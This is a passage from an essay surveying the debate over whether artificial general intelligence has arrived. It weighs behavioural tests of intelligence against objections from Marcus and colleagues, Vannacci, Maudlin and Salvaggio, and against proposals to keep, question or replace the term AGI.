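They also rejected conditions that other definitions impose. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reply to the objection that models learn inefficiently: a chess master who needed ten years is just as good as one who needed a single year. Chollet would disagree, because his measure rates the faster learner as more intelligent. The comparison works well for a skill somebody already has, but it is less helpful to an employer who wants to know how long a system will take to learn its next job. They also denied that intelligence requires autonomy, and compared models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

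Chen and colleagues judge intelligence by behaviour, as we do with other people because we can't look inside their heads. By that standard, the collection would be as intelligent as the single model if it performed equally well. Most of the replies criticise this reliance on behaviour.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that high test scores don't establish it. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to recognize when a photograph had people in it, even in new photographs, though nobody would conclude that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. They also describe a study in which language models and people often gave news sources the same ratings for different reasons. When the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold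 judgement, while the models stayed confident.

These examples are a better argument for testing behaviour more widely than for giving up on it as a measure. A pigeon's limits soon show if we ask it to do anything else, and the models' overconfidence was visible in their answers. Some of the weaknesses that Marcus and his colleagues list, such as difficulty with long tasks, have also become less serious. Models now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day.

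Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, makes a different objection. Vannacci thinks training to predict the next token explains a language model's behaviour without mentioning intelligence, and argues that we have no such rival explanation for people because we don't know how the brain produces intelligent behaviour. But knowing how engineers trained a network doesn't tell us what it learned to do. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had to examine Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations to find out how it adds. Vannacci's argument also has the strange consequence that if neuroscientists explained the brain completely, we would no longer have a reason to call people intelligent.

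In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the same problem as Block's machine of stored answers. He compared judging intelligence to judging whether fruit in a shop grew on a plant. A quick look is normally enough, but not when we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. His argument is a reason to look inside AI systems before deciding whether they are intelligent, but we can't predict from it what we will find. Another commenter suggested that general intelligence requires the ability to transfer knowledge across domains, and the evidence on that is mixed.

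Before Chen and colleagues, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* also said that AGI had arrived. It compared language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was general too. The comparison fairly shows that a general system can perform poorly. But ENIAC was general because people could program it to do different calculations, which makes it more like the toolkit than like a person who can work out what to do.

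### Should we drop the term?

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim in *Nature* to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced AI since Turing. In philosophy, functionalism usually defines a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. A functionalist could therefore reject the machine made of stored answers and care a lot about whether knowledge from one task affects the others.

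Salvaggio also co-wrote *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people seem to share a goal because they use the same word for it. Under the eight definitions in the table, two laboratories could easily both promise AGI while one built a collection of specialized systems to do paid work and the other built a single model that learned new games quickly.

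Aguilera Briones would keep the term AGI but ask who wrote each definition, who gains from it, who can check whether a system meets it and who may change it. These questions matter most when money or legal rights depend on whether a system counts as AGI. A company that sells AI has an interest in a definition its own products will soon meet, although that doesn't make the definition wrong.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would replace the term AGI. *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was*, a commentary on their paper, compares AGI to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed escaped from burning objects. Goldfeder's group proposes aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any important task and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. A system could meet this standard with many specialised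 networks, provided it could produce new ones quickly. An automated toolkit would therefore fit this description better than it fits most of the definitions of AGI above.
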